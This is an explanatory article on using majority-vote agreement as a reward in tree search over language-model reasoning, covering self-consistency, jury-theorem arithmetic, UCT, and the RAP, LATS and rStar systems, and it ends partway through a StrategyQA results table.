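# Majority-vote rewards in tree search over language-model reasoning, and what happens when the majority is wrong

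## Majority voting and tree search over reasoning paths

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it can pick each token at random from those it rates as likely, so asking it the same question ten times may produce ten different solutions. Majority voting samples several complete solutions and returns the most common final answer. Tree search builds solutions step by step, trying alternatives at each step and mostly extending the branches that have scored well so far. Some systems combine the two by searching a tree of reasoning steps without an answer key and scoring each finished solution by how many others reach the same answer. This score is reliable only under conditions where the majority tends to be correct.

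### Sampling and voting

A reasoning path is one chain of written steps from a question to a final answer. In the early work on step-by-step prompting, researchers usually let the model take the likeliest token every time ("greedy decoding"), which yields a single path. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many paths at random, throwing away the reasoning, and counting only the final answers. They called this self-consistency. With $m$ sampled paths ending in answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

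$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

which is simply the answer with the highest count.

In one of their test problems, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. They are at miles 20 and 45, so the answer is 25. Google's PaLM-540B, decoding greedily, subtracted the first stop from the whole trip and answered 40, while two of its sampled paths reached 25. Suppose, hypothetically, that four of ten sampled paths end in 25, three in 40, two in 45 and one in 35. Self-consistency returns 25, which has a vote share (the fraction of paths that end in it) of 0.4. This is strictly a plurality, but the literature still calls it a "majority vote", and "majority answer" here means the most frequent answer whether or not it has more than half the votes.

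Majority voting produced large gains for the models of 2022. With 40 samples per question, PaLM-540B's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The first few samples can provide most of the gain. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the much smaller UL2-20B scored 19.7% with one sampled path, 24.9% with five, 25.3% with ten and 26.9% with forty. Weighting each vote by the path's probability, corrected for length, made almost no difference (74.1% for PaLM-540B on GSM8K), because the model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions.

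Wang and colleagues hypothesized that vote counts carry information because correct reasoning paths, however varied, tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. They also found that the winning answer's vote share correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. This correlation makes vote share tempting as a reward, but it holds across a whole set of problems, and on a particular problem most samples may still give the same wrong answer. In the cycling problem, the answer 40 comes from forgetting the second stop, a natural slip that most of the samples could make.

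### When the vote finds the correct answer

The oldest result here is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives a modern statement, in which voters choose between two alternatives, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that voters are right or wrong independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and tends to 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of a group of 11 is right with probability 0.753, and the majority of a group of 101 with probability 0.979. If each voter is right only 51% of the time, the probability is 0.737 even with 1,001 voters.

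Those figures are from List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, who also showed that with more than two options, the correct one needs only to be more likely than each wrong one, even if its probability is below one half. It is then the most likely plurality winner for any number of voters, and its chance of winning tends to 1 as voters are added. For a language model, this means that the correct answer has to be the population mode, the answer the model would give most often over unlimited samples. An answer that appears in only 30% of samples can meet that condition if the errors are spread over enough different answers, but not on a yes-or-no question, where the other 70% would all give the same wrong answer.

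The same arithmetic works against the correct answer when the most probable answer is wrong. Both rows below use probabilities that List and Goodin calculated, and in both a single sample is correct 30% of the time. They calculated the second row for a correct option with probability 0.40, but the numbers are the same if that option is wrong.

| Probability of each answer on one sample | Sole winner of the vote | 11 samples | 51 | 101 | 301 |
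|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 0.30; wrong 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | the correct answer | 0.360 | 0.653 | 0.812 | 0.980 |
| Correct 0.30; wrong 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | the wrong answer at 0.40 | 0.512 | 0.770 | 0.873 | 0.980 |

So with 301 samples, one of two models with the same accuracy per sample can be almost certainly right and the other almost certainly wrong. In the second row, voting is already worse than taking a single sample at 51 samples, where the correct answer wins at most 23% of the time, compared with 30% for one sample. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calls this backfire, and defines it as a 64-sample vote whose expected accuracy is below that of one sample.

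Several recent papers state that majority voting over a language model's samples converges on the model's most likely answer (the mode), whether or not it is correct. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves this from the law of large numbers. Two answers' vote shares converge to their probabilities, so the chance that the correct answer outpolls a given wrong one tends to 1 if the correct answer is more likely and to 0 if it is less likely. (If they are equally likely, it tends to one half.) *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes plurality voting as a "mode amplifier", and its proposition covers both correct and incorrect modes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) contrasts voting with coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct. On a problem where the mode is wrong but the correct answer is reachable, voting accuracy falls to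 0 as samples accumulate, while coverage rises to 1. Over a whole benchmark, voting accuracy therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the mode is correct.

How fast does the vote settle? Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, a method that steers a model's writing by sampling completions of its partial answers, prove an exponential rate. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct answer $a^\star$ on one sample, $q_a$ the probability of a wrong answer $a$, and $q_{\max}$ the largest of these. If the $N$ samples are independent and identically distributed, and if $p > q_{\max}$, then

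$$P(\hat a \neq a^\star) \;\le\; \sum_{a \neq a^\star} \exp\!\left(-\frac{N(p-q_a)^2}{2}\right) \;\le\; (|\mathcal A|-1)\exp\!\left(-\frac{N(p-q_{\max})^2}{2}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers. The proof takes one wrong answer at a time. Score each sample +1 if it gives the correct answer, −1 if it gives the wrong answer in question, and 0 otherwise. The average score has expectation $p - q_a$, which is positive, and the wrong answer can draw level only if the observed average falls to zero or below. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of bounded independent variables strays from its expectation, makes that exponentially unlikely. Adding up over the wrong answers finishes the argument.

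The bound is loose at realistic sample sizes. For the first row of the table, it guarantees an error below about 0.67 at 301 samples, while the true error is 0.02. Guaranteeing 0.02 takes roughly 1,000 samples. The gap $p - q_{\max}$ matters more because it enters the bound squared, so halving the correct answer's lead quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee.

However, the bound depends on the assumption that $p > q_{\max}$, which nobody can check without knowing the correct answer. The proof requires only that $a^\star$ be the most probable answer, not that it be correct. If the most probable answer is wrong, the same inequality bounds the chance that the vote returns any other answer, including the correct one.

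With human juries, people usually worry about the independence assumption, since jurors hear the same witnesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a trade-off here. Votes become independent once all their common causes are held fixed, but if those causes include misleading evidence, the voters may well be wrong more often than right. Repeated sampling from a language model is an unusually clean case of this. Separate samples are independent when the question, the prompt and the model's weights are all fixed. The whole risk is then that the other assumption fails, because for some questions that same combination of question, prompt and weights makes a wrong answer the most likely one. Wrong answers also don't necessarily become more varied as models improve. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that switching on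 a model's reasoning mode made two independently drawn wrong answers more likely to match. How often the most likely answer is wrong in practice has to be measured, and the rates vary a good deal with the questions and the model.

### Searching a tree of steps

Self-consistency draws every path from scratch, whereas Monte Carlo tree search can go back to the second step of a solution and try again if the third is where things tend to go wrong. Rémi Coulom named the method in 2006, in work on programs that play board games, and it later became part of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap.

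*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to apply it to a language model's reasoning. The root of the tree is the question. Each node below it is a partial solution, each edge adds a step, and a route from the root to a final answer is a reasoning path. In the cycling problem, one branch from the root might begin "the second stop is at mile 45" and another "after the first stop, 40 miles remain". The second branch is correct so far. It leads to 25 if the next step subtracts the last 15 miles, but to 40 if the solution stops there. The search stores two numbers for each node: $N$, the number of times it has passed through the node, and $Q$, the total reward from those visits.

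The search repeats a cycle of four phases until it has used up its budget:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search moves down the existing tree, choosing one child at each level, until it reaches a node with no children.
2. **Expansion.** The language model proposes several possible next steps from that node, and each becomes a new child. If the node already holds a final answer, the search skips this phase and the next.
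3. **Simulation.** From the current node the model carries on, step after step, until it reaches a final answer. A pass that ends in a finished path is called a rollout.
4. **Backpropagation.** The finished path receives a reward $r$, and the search updates every node on the route from the root: $Q \leftarrow Q + r$ and $N \leftarrow N + 1$.

Selection needs a rule, because always taking the branch with the best average would lock the search onto whatever got lucky first. The usual rule is UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. It picks the child with the highest value of

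$$\frac{Q}{N} + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}.$$

The first term is the child's average reward so far. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the child's visits accumulate, and the constant $w$ sets its weight. (Hao and colleagues use $Q$ for the average itself. Here $Q$ is a running total, so the formula divides it by the number of visits.) A child with no visits has an infinite bonus, so in the plain version of the rule the search tries it before returning to its siblings.

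Suppose the root has ten visits, six through branch A with a total reward of 4 and four through branch B with a total reward of 2, and $w = 1$. Branch A has the higher score, so the next rollout goes through A. The reward from that rollout determines which branch the search selects next.

| | Branch A: $Q$, $N$ | Score of A | Branch B: $Q$, $N$ | Score of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
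| Before the rollout | 4, 6 | 1.286 | 2, 4 | 1.259 | A |
| After a reward of 1 | 5, 7 | 1.300 | 2, 4 | 1.274 | A |
| After a reward of 0 | 4, 7 | 1.157 | 2, 4 | 1.274 | B |

B's score rises slightly in both cases, even though the search did not visit B, because the root now has eleven visits and B's share of them is smaller.

When the budget runs out, the search still has to choose an answer from the tree. Hao and colleagues list several ways of doing this: follow the highest-valued child at each step from the root, take the leaf with the most visits, or take the path that earned the highest reward. All three depend on the rewards being right, and the last often worked best for them.

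In tree search, "backpropagation" means adding a number to some counters. The term is easily confused with its better-known meaning in neural network training, where backpropagation works backward through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error, so that the training procedure can adjust the weights. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes a corresponding distinction between rewards in search, which guide the work on one problem without changing the model's weights, and rewards in reinforcement learning, which change the weights lastingly through gradient updates. A mistaken reward in search can therefore spoil the answer to the current question, whereas one in training can affect every later question.

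### What takes the place of the final score

In Go, the reward at the end of a rollout depends on who won, which the rules settle even if the simulated moves were poor or random. No such rule determines whether a reasoning path that ends in "25" is correct. Sometimes the result can be checked another way, such as by running a program against tests, and Wei and colleagues judge tree search most effective where a reliable check on the final result exists. For an ordinary question without an answer key, the reward $r$ has to come from something else. Another model could assess the solution, or the search could sample several paths and reward each one according to how many of the others reach the same answer. The 2024 system rStar takes its final reward from this kind of vote.

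Li and colleagues use a coarser version in their own method, giving a completion a reward of 1 if its answer matches the majority and 0 otherwise. They compared this with rewards based on the model's confidence in its own tokens, and the majority-vote rewards came closest to those an answer key would have given. This is decent evidence that agreement can stand in for an answer key on average, on the benchmarks they tried. But when the most common answer to a question is wrong, the method still gives that answer a reward of 1.

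Using a vote inside a search also weakens the statistical case for it. Li and colleagues pool the answers from all their completions and cite their exponential bound in support, but the theorem requires draws from a single distribution, and these completions start from different partial solutions. The problem is worse in tree search because paths in one branch share their opening steps, including any mistakes, and the rewards from earlier votes determine which branches produce more paths.

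## Votes on single reasoning steps: RAP and LATS

In a same-prefix vote, all the samples continue from the same partial solution, so the vote doesn't mix different starting points. Two systems from 2023, RAP and LATS, used these votes to score single steps inside a tree. The majority can still be wrong, because the most likely answer to a step may be incorrect.

### How RAP scores a step

Hao and colleagues introduced RAP, short for Reasoning via Planning, in a May 2023 paper. On math word problems, each step in RAP is a sub-question and its answer. In one of the example problems in RAP's prompt, Ali has four ten-dollar bills and six twenty-dollar bills, gives half the money to his sister and spends three fifths of the rest on dinner. The first sub-question is how much money Ali has in total. Later steps can use the answer, 160 dollars, as a known value. The last sub-question repeats the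 problem's original question.

The reward for a step combines two numbers. For the first, $r_1$, the system asks the model whether the new sub-question is useful and takes the probability of the word "Yes". For the second, $r_2$, the model answers the sub-question several times, and the proportion of the most frequent answer becomes the "confidence of the state". The reward is their weighted geometric mean,

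$$r = r_1^{\alpha} \, r_2^{\,1-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the self-evaluation.

Suppose that nine of ten sampled answers put Ali's total at 160 dollars, that the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.4, and that $\alpha = 0.5$. The reward is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.6$, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.65. A low value in either term reduces the geometric mean more than it reduces the ordinary average, and a zero in either term makes the reward zero.

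These rewards sit on every step of a path, whereas the search in the previous section had a single reward at the end. RAP therefore needs a different way of passing them back up the tree. The value of taking step $a_t$ from state $s_t$ is

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \max \, \operatorname{avg}(r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots, r_l),$$

where the maximum runs over the continuations from that step to the end of a path. Say the step about Ali's total, with its reward of 0.6, has two continuations so far. One finishes in a single further step with a reward of 0.8, for an average of 0.7. The other takes two more steps, with rewards of 0.5 and 0.7, and averages 0.6. The step's value is then 0.7. Averaging along the path keeps long solutions from scoring well merely because they have more steps to add up. Taking the maximum means that a bad continuation never lowers the value of a step that also has a good one, which makes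 sense if the rewards are accurate. If they aren't, one overrated continuation can prop up a step however many poor ones the search finds later.

Sampling several answers to every sub-question takes a lot of compute, so when RAP simulates a path to its end, it drops the confidence term and picks each next step using the part of the reward that needs less compute.

### What the vote added to RAP

Hao and colleagues tested RAP on GSM8K, the grade-school math problems, with LLaMA-33B:

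| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 29.4% |
| Self-consistency, 10 samples | 46.8% |
| RAP, 1 iteration | 40.0% |
| RAP, 10 iterations, one path chosen by reward | 48.6% |
| RAP, 10 iterations, answers aggregated | 51.6% |

So choosing a path by its reward beat plain voting by 1.8 points, and pooling the answers from different iterations added another 3. But RAP's ten iterations used many more model calls than ten samples would, because each iteration proposes several sub-questions at a new node and samples several answers to each.

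The paper's comparison of rewards, on the first 300 GSM8K problems, can't show how much of this came from the confidence term, because every version includes that term. With confidence alone, ten iterations reached 44.7%. Adding self-evaluation raised this to 45.0%, a gain of one problem out of 300 (with aggregation, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 50.3%). Self-evaluation made a real difference only when the search had a single iteration, where accuracy rose from 35.0% to 41.0%.

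A later experiment did isolate the vote. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2024) reran RAP on GSM8K and MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, with random numbers between 0 and 1 in place of one reward term or the other. The experiment appears in *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers*, which introduced rStar.

| Accuracy (%) | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MultiArith | LLaMA2-7B, MultiArith |
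|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP unchanged | 56.25 | 24.34 | 91.11 | 57.22 |
| Random self-evaluation | 55.50 | 22.90 | 90.56 | 52.78 |
| Random vote share | 49.66 | 22.67 | 81.11 | 47.22 |

The vote share clearly carried information, usually more than the model's evaluation of its own sub-questions, but it wasn't the main source of RAP's advantage. Mistral-7B scored 36.46% on GSM8K with a single chain of thought, and RAP kept about two thirds of its gain over that baseline when the vote share was replaced with random noise.

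On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, Qi and colleagues found that RAP's accuracy levelled off and even declined after four rollouts, while self-consistency kept improving with more samples. They attribute this partly to RAP having only one type of action, proposing the next sub-question, which limits the variety of paths it can explore. The reward may also have contributed, because a longer search finds more paths, making it more likely that the path with the highest reward is one whose reward is too high.

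RAP's early lead over voting also did not carry over to newer models. In the same paper, RAP scored 80.59% on GSM8K with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, against 84.69% for a vote among 128 samples. With Phi3-mini, it did worse than a single chain of thought (81.88% against 83.45%). In *Beyond Answer Voting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) got 91.89% on GSM8K from three votes with Qwen2.5-7B, a model less than a quarter the size of the one used for RAP's original scores.

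### How LATS adds feedback

LATS, or Language Agent Tree Search, followed in October 2023. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, designed it for agents, meaning language models that can act on something outside themselves and read the result. A step might be a Wikipedia search, a click in an online shop or a complete program to run. The value of a new node $s$ is

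$$V(s) = \lambda \, \mathrm{LM}(s) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{SC}(s).$$

Here $\mathrm{LM}(s)$ is the score the model gives the path so far, after receiving the environment's response to the step. $\mathrm{SC}(s)$ is a self-consistency score, which is higher for actions the model proposes repeatedly when it samples several from the same state. The vote is over possible next actions, rather than over answers to one sub-question as in RAP.

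For example, suppose three of five sampled actions are the same Wikipedia search, counted as a self-consistency score of 0.6, and the model rates the path at 0.8. The node's value is then 0.7 with $\lambda = 0.5$, and 0.76 with $\lambda = 0.8$, the setting for programming and shopping tasks. Because the value is a sum, agreement can make up for a poor rating. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a unanimous action gets at least 0.5 even if the model rates the path at zero, whereas RAP's geometric mean would give zero.

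This value is only a starting estimate. When a path ends, the environment returns a reward $r$, and the search averages it into every node on the path:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \frac{V(s)\,(N(s)-1) + r}{N(s)}.$$

The initial estimate counts as one visit. If the first path through the node above fails, with $r = 0$, the node's value falls from 0.7 to 0.35, and a second failure lowers it to 0.23. Outside feedback can therefore outweigh a consensus among the samples. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which is included in the prompt for later attempts. This might correct a shared mistake that simple resampling would repeat, although on the shopping task the reflections were often too generic to be useful.

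The source of the feedback determines what it can correct. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, the system gets feedback from the environment on whether its final answer is correct, which amounts to having an answer key. The search can try up to 50 paths and stops when one succeeds, so its score of 0.63 with GPT-3.5 is closer to coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is right) than to the accuracy of a method that has to choose an answer without this feedback.

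In programming, the feedback is weaker. The model writes a few tests from the task description, and the reward is the percentage that its program passes. This can expose crashes and plain bugs. But if the model has misunderstood the description, its tests may contain the same mistake, and the wrong program passes them. The tests were still useful overall. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, LATS with GPT-4 solved 92.7% when Zhou and colleagues ran the benchmark's real tests at the end, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 without it.

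There is very little evidence that the self-consistency term itself helped. When Zhou and colleagues removed it on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, the success rate fell from 0.44 to 0.40, a difference of two games out of 50. Removing the model's own score had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy on HotPotQA from 0.63 to 0.37.

### When every sample misreads the step

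Both systems assume that a step is more trustworthy if the model keeps producing it. Hao and colleagues write that higher confidence "typically leads to a more reliable reasoning step". "Typically" is reasonable given the results with random vote shares, but the exceptions are a problem because they can't be identified from the vote.

Liu and colleagues discuss a GSM8K problem in which 30 bees leave, 15 return, and another 60 leave. The task is to find how many come back when all the bees still outside return, and the answer is 75. One of their sampled solutions added 30 and 60 to get 90, without subtracting the 15 that had already returned. A separate single chain of thought also gave 90.

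Suppose RAP is searching for a solution to this problem. The model generates a sub-question about how many bees are outside after the second group leaves, but all ten sampled answers are 90, the number that have left, so the confidence is 1. Elsewhere in the tree, it generates a sub-question about how many bees are outside after the first 15 return, and gets the correct answer, 15, seven times out of ten. If the model assigns both sub-questions a 0.81 probability of being useful and $\alpha = 0.5$, the misread step gets a reward of 0.90 and the correct one gets 0.75.

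The self-evaluation doesn't catch the mistake, because the sub-question is useful and only its answer is wrong. Sampling more answers would only measure more precisely how often the model makes the same misreading. Later votes don't help much either, because once 90 is among the known values, the model will probably repeat it in the final answer, and the path will get another high reward. A same-prefix vote measures how consistently the model continues from a partial solution, even when that solution already contains the error.

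Qi and colleagues examined wrong solutions and found that many came from misunderstanding the question, for instance by missing one of its conditions.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that survive resampling. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples and the model's greedy answer all had the same meaning and were wrong. Across Qwen and Llama models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. A detector that relied on disagreement among samples did no better than guessing on the self-consistent errors, which is nearly true by definition because the samples had to agree for an error to count. The trend with size is more informative, because it means a growing share of the remaining errors are ones a vote can't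 reveal. The study tested whole answers to short science and trivia questions, so the rates may differ for reasoning steps, but a RAP sub-question is a fairly similar task.

Voting on steps can work extremely well when the model rarely misreads them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had GPT-4.1-mini solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. The prompt contained the strategy, and each call had to produce just the next move and the resulting position. For every move, the system kept sampling until one candidate was three votes ahead. If the correct move has probability $p$ and faces a single rival, it wins a race to a lead of $k$ votes with probability

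$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

With $k = 3$, voting selects the correct move 99.9% of the time when each sample is right 90% of the time. When each sample is right only 40% of the time, voting selects the correct move 23% of the time, which is worse than taking a single sample. Meyerson and colleagues note that voting on steps, like voting on whole answers, requires that no wrong option be more likely than the correct one.

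Even on this uniform task, some steps were much harder than others for no apparent reason. If every step had the same error rate, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones, and it fell when the system discarded such answers. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest rewording the prompt between samples, so that one unlucky phrasing doesn't affect every vote. In the bee problem, a reworded sub-question might help the model notice the 15 that came back.

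Liu and colleagues instead compare the intermediate claims in three finished solutions and have a larger model check the ones that conflict. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method corrected 60 of the 442 wrong votes in which at least one of the three answers was right, but only 3 of the 864 in which none was. It doesn't change unanimous answers, so if all three solutions had arrived at 90 bees, the answer would have stayed at 90.

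## Vote share as the reward for a finished path: rStar and Alpha-SQL

RAP and LATS use votes to score single steps. rStar, which Qi and colleagues introduced in August 2024, gives a step no reward until a path through it reaches a final answer. The reward then depends on how strongly repeated samples agree on that answer. Qi and colleagues designed rStar for models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their experiment with random rewards in RAP had convinced them that models this small judge their own steps little better than chance.

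### How rStar builds and scores a path

rStar has five ways of extending a partial solution, where RAP has one. The model can write a single reasoning step, write all the remaining steps, or pose and answer the next sub-question as in RAP. After a sub-question, it can answer the same sub-question again, this time from a prompt with examples of step-by-step reasoning. At the start, it can also restate the problem as a numbered list of conditions, which is meant to prevent misreadings. For the bee problem, the list would put the return of the 15 bees on a line of its own.

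Adding these four actions to RAP's sub-questions raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on 200 GSM8K questions from 70.5% to 75.0%, a gain of only nine questions. Four of those nine came when the restatement action was added.

Every node starts with a value of zero, so the search first expands the tree at random. When a path reaches a final answer, its last node receives a reward, and the search adds the same reward to every earlier node on the path. Qi and colleagues define the reward as "the likelihood (confidence) of self-consistency majority voting", which is a vote share. Under the ordinary UCT rule, a node's value is therefore the average vote share of the finished paths through it.

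Suppose three paths through a node have earned rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The node then has $Q = 1.5$ and $N = 3$, for an average of 0.5. If only the best continuation counted, as in RAP, the node's value would be 0.8. Averaging makes rStar less sensitive to a single overrated path, but it doesn't help if most paths through the node end in the same popular wrong answer.

The paper says that under this reward, "actions that frequently lead to correct answers receive higher rewards". Without an answer key, the search can only reward actions that frequently lead to popular answers. Qi and colleagues are aware of this problem, since they object that plain self-consistency "requires most traces to be correct", which they say is often not the case for small models. Strictly, the correct answer only has to be the most common one, but their objection is fair, and it applies just as much to a reward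 based on the same kind of vote.

### Which samples vote

Neither the paper nor its appendix specifies which samples count in rStar's vote. The vote could be among samples that share a prefix or among all finished paths in the tree.

The choice of vote can change the reward a great deal. In the cycling problem, a path might correctly place the stops at miles 20 and 45, then answer 25. If nine of ten fresh completions that start after the stops are placed also answer 25, a same-prefix vote gives a reward of 0.9. If only two of the eight finished paths in the tree answer 25, a tree-wide vote gives 0.25.

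The same-prefix vote is better here because it protects a correct path from a wrong majority elsewhere in the tree. However, it would give an equally high reward to a path that has already left out the second stop, since nearly all completions from there would end in 40. A tree-wide vote can expose a mistake that only one branch makes. But its vote shares, unlike those of a same-prefix vote, change whenever another path finishes, so the search must either keep old rewards or recalculate them.

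rStar's published call and token counts suggest that it uses a same-prefix vote. With LLaMA2-7B, 32 rollouts on a GSM8K question took an average of 167 model calls and 367,100 generated tokens, or about 2,200 tokens per call. A complete solution rarely needs more than a couple of hundred tokens, so each call probably returned a batch of samples, as a same-prefix vote would require. The high token counts could also come from the model continuing to generate text after its answer.

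### A second model as checker

After the last rollout, rStar has to choose one of the finished paths. Qi and colleagues tried several existing ways of ranking them, but no single one reliably identified a path with the correct answer. So they added a second language model as a checker. For each path, rStar keeps the steps up to a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through, and the checker writes the rest. The path passes if the checker reaches the same final answer. rStar then multiplies each passing path's reward by the confidence of its final node and returns the path with the highest product, so the vote still influences the choice.

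In one example from the paper, the problem is to find the product $abc$ given $a+b=8$, $b+c=-3$ and $a+c=-5$. The candidate path reaches the correct answer, −120. One completion by the checker also reaches −120, but another miscalculates $c$ as −2 instead of −8 and reaches −30. A correct path can therefore fail because of the checker's own mistake.

A wrong path can also pass, because the checker works from the path's own opening steps. If those steps already put 90 bees outside the hive, the checker may carry that number through to the end. The check works best when the mistake comes after the cut or when the checker detects a problem in the steps it was given.

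*Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), instead gives rStar's reward during the search as the rate of agreement with the second model. But in the method that Qi and colleagues set out, the second model acts only after the search. *rStar*, the slides by Qi, Ma and colleagues for the ICLR conference, also shows generation and verification as separate stages. The confusion may come from the rStar paper's introduction, which presents the second model's check as a way to "effectively guide the exploration".

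The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues lists rStar's reward as majority voting, which matches the rStar paper. Elsewhere, the survey cites rStar as an example of a setting where numeric checkers or unit tests provide stable supervision, but rStar has neither.

If the second model supplied the reward, its disagreement could steer the search away from a wrong majority answer. In rStar as published, the first model's reward depends only on how often its own answers agree, and the second model can help select a correct answer only if the search has already found it.

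### Correct paths that lost the vote

Qi and colleagues tested five small models from 2023 and 2024, with Phi3-mini as the checker for all of them, including itself. On GSM8K, the results were:

| Accuracy (%) | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Phi3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 12.51 | 36.46 | 47.23 | 74.53 | 83.45 |
| Vote among 128 samples | 23.05 | 57.25 | 67.55 | 84.69 | 88.68 |
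| rStar's tree, majority answer | 27.22 | 64.59 | 74.38 | 88.70 | 90.44 |
| rStar's tree, checker | 63.91 | 81.88 | 85.52 | 91.13 | 90.67 |

The result is most striking for LLaMA2-7B. The majority answer in its trees was correct on 27.22% of the questions, while the checker's selection was correct on 63.91%. The checker can choose only among paths already in the tree, so the tree contained a correct answer for at least 63.91% of the questions. Therefore, on at least 36.69% of the questions, the majority answer was wrong even though the tree contained a correct one.

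The search found those answers even though its reward came from the same model's votes, which is encouraging. UCT's bonus for rarely visited branches and the variety of actions probably helped, because they keep the search from settling entirely on whatever is popular early.

The jump in accuracy is less convincing evidence for the checking method because Phi3-mini is much better at these problems than LLaMA2-7B. A path passes if it matches the answer Phi3-mini reaches, so the check partly replaces LLaMA2-7B's answers with Phi3-mini's. Phi3-mini alone scored 83.45% with a single chain of thought, which is higher than either LLaMA2-7B or Mistral-7B scored with the checker. LLaMA3-8B with the checker beat that figure, but not the 86.35% that Phi3-mini got from a vote among eight of its own samples. Only LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with the checker beat every result Phi3-mini achieved alone.

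When Phi3-mini checks its own paths, the gain almost disappears. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 90.44% to 90.67%, or about three questions out of 1,319. Its accuracy didn't change on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, and it solved only one more of 500 competition problems from MATH.

A separate experiment kept LLaMA3-8B-Instruct as the model that builds the tree and varied the checker:

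| Checker | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| None (majority answer) | 88.70 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct itself | 88.78 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct | 89.52 |
| Phi3-mini | 91.13 |
| GPT-4 | 92.57 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the choice of checker generally doesn't affect the method's effectiveness, citing the small gap between Phi3-mini and GPT-4. That conclusion seems too strong, because the model got only about one more question right when it checked its own work, but about fifty more when GPT-4 checked it.

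This pattern may arise because a stronger checker solves more problems correctly, or because a checker from another family makes different mistakes. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it has no weak checker unrelated to LLaMA3. Either way, when a model completes its own partial solution, the result is much like one more sample in a vote among completions of the same prefix, so it's not surprising that it rarely overturns the majority.

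Asking the model whether a path is correct was no better. When LLaMA3-8B-Instruct verified its own paths this way, accuracy fell from 88.70% to 86.63%.

### What the tree and its reward contributed

Qi and colleagues also ran the checker on 128 independent samples, without a tree. When a majority vote chose the answer, tree search with LLaMA3-8B scored 6.8 points higher on GSM8K than independent sampling (74.38% against 67.55%). With Phi3-mini as the checker, the gap shrank to half a point (85.52% against 85.06%). For LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the gap shrank from 4.0 points to 1.1.

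So plain sampling had also found a correct answer on at least 85% of the questions. The tree's main contribution was to make the correct answer common enough to win a vote, which is much less useful once a better method than voting selects the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several pieces of common knowledge, more of the tree's lead remained. It fell from 2.2 points to 2.0 for LLaMA3-8B, and from 4.8 to 3.0 for the Instruct version.

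The tree search also took a lot of computation. At 200 tokens per solution, 128 self-consistency samples use about 26,000 tokens per question, less than a tenth of what rStar generated in the two cases where Qi and colleagues measured its token use. Running rStar on the GSM8K test set took about four and a half days per model on a single A100, a data-center graphics chip. With as many tokens as rStar, self-consistency could have drawn well over a thousand samples. The extra samples might not have improved the vote much, but they would have given the checker more paths to choose from.

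StrategyQA also provides a clear case of more votes making things worse. All five models did worse with 128 samples than with eight:

| Accuracy on StrategyQA (%) | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Phi3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 58.82 | 65.65 | 64.05 | 68.41 | 63.61 |
| Vote among 8 samples | 59.10 | 65.50 | 63.76 | 68.26 | 64.34 |
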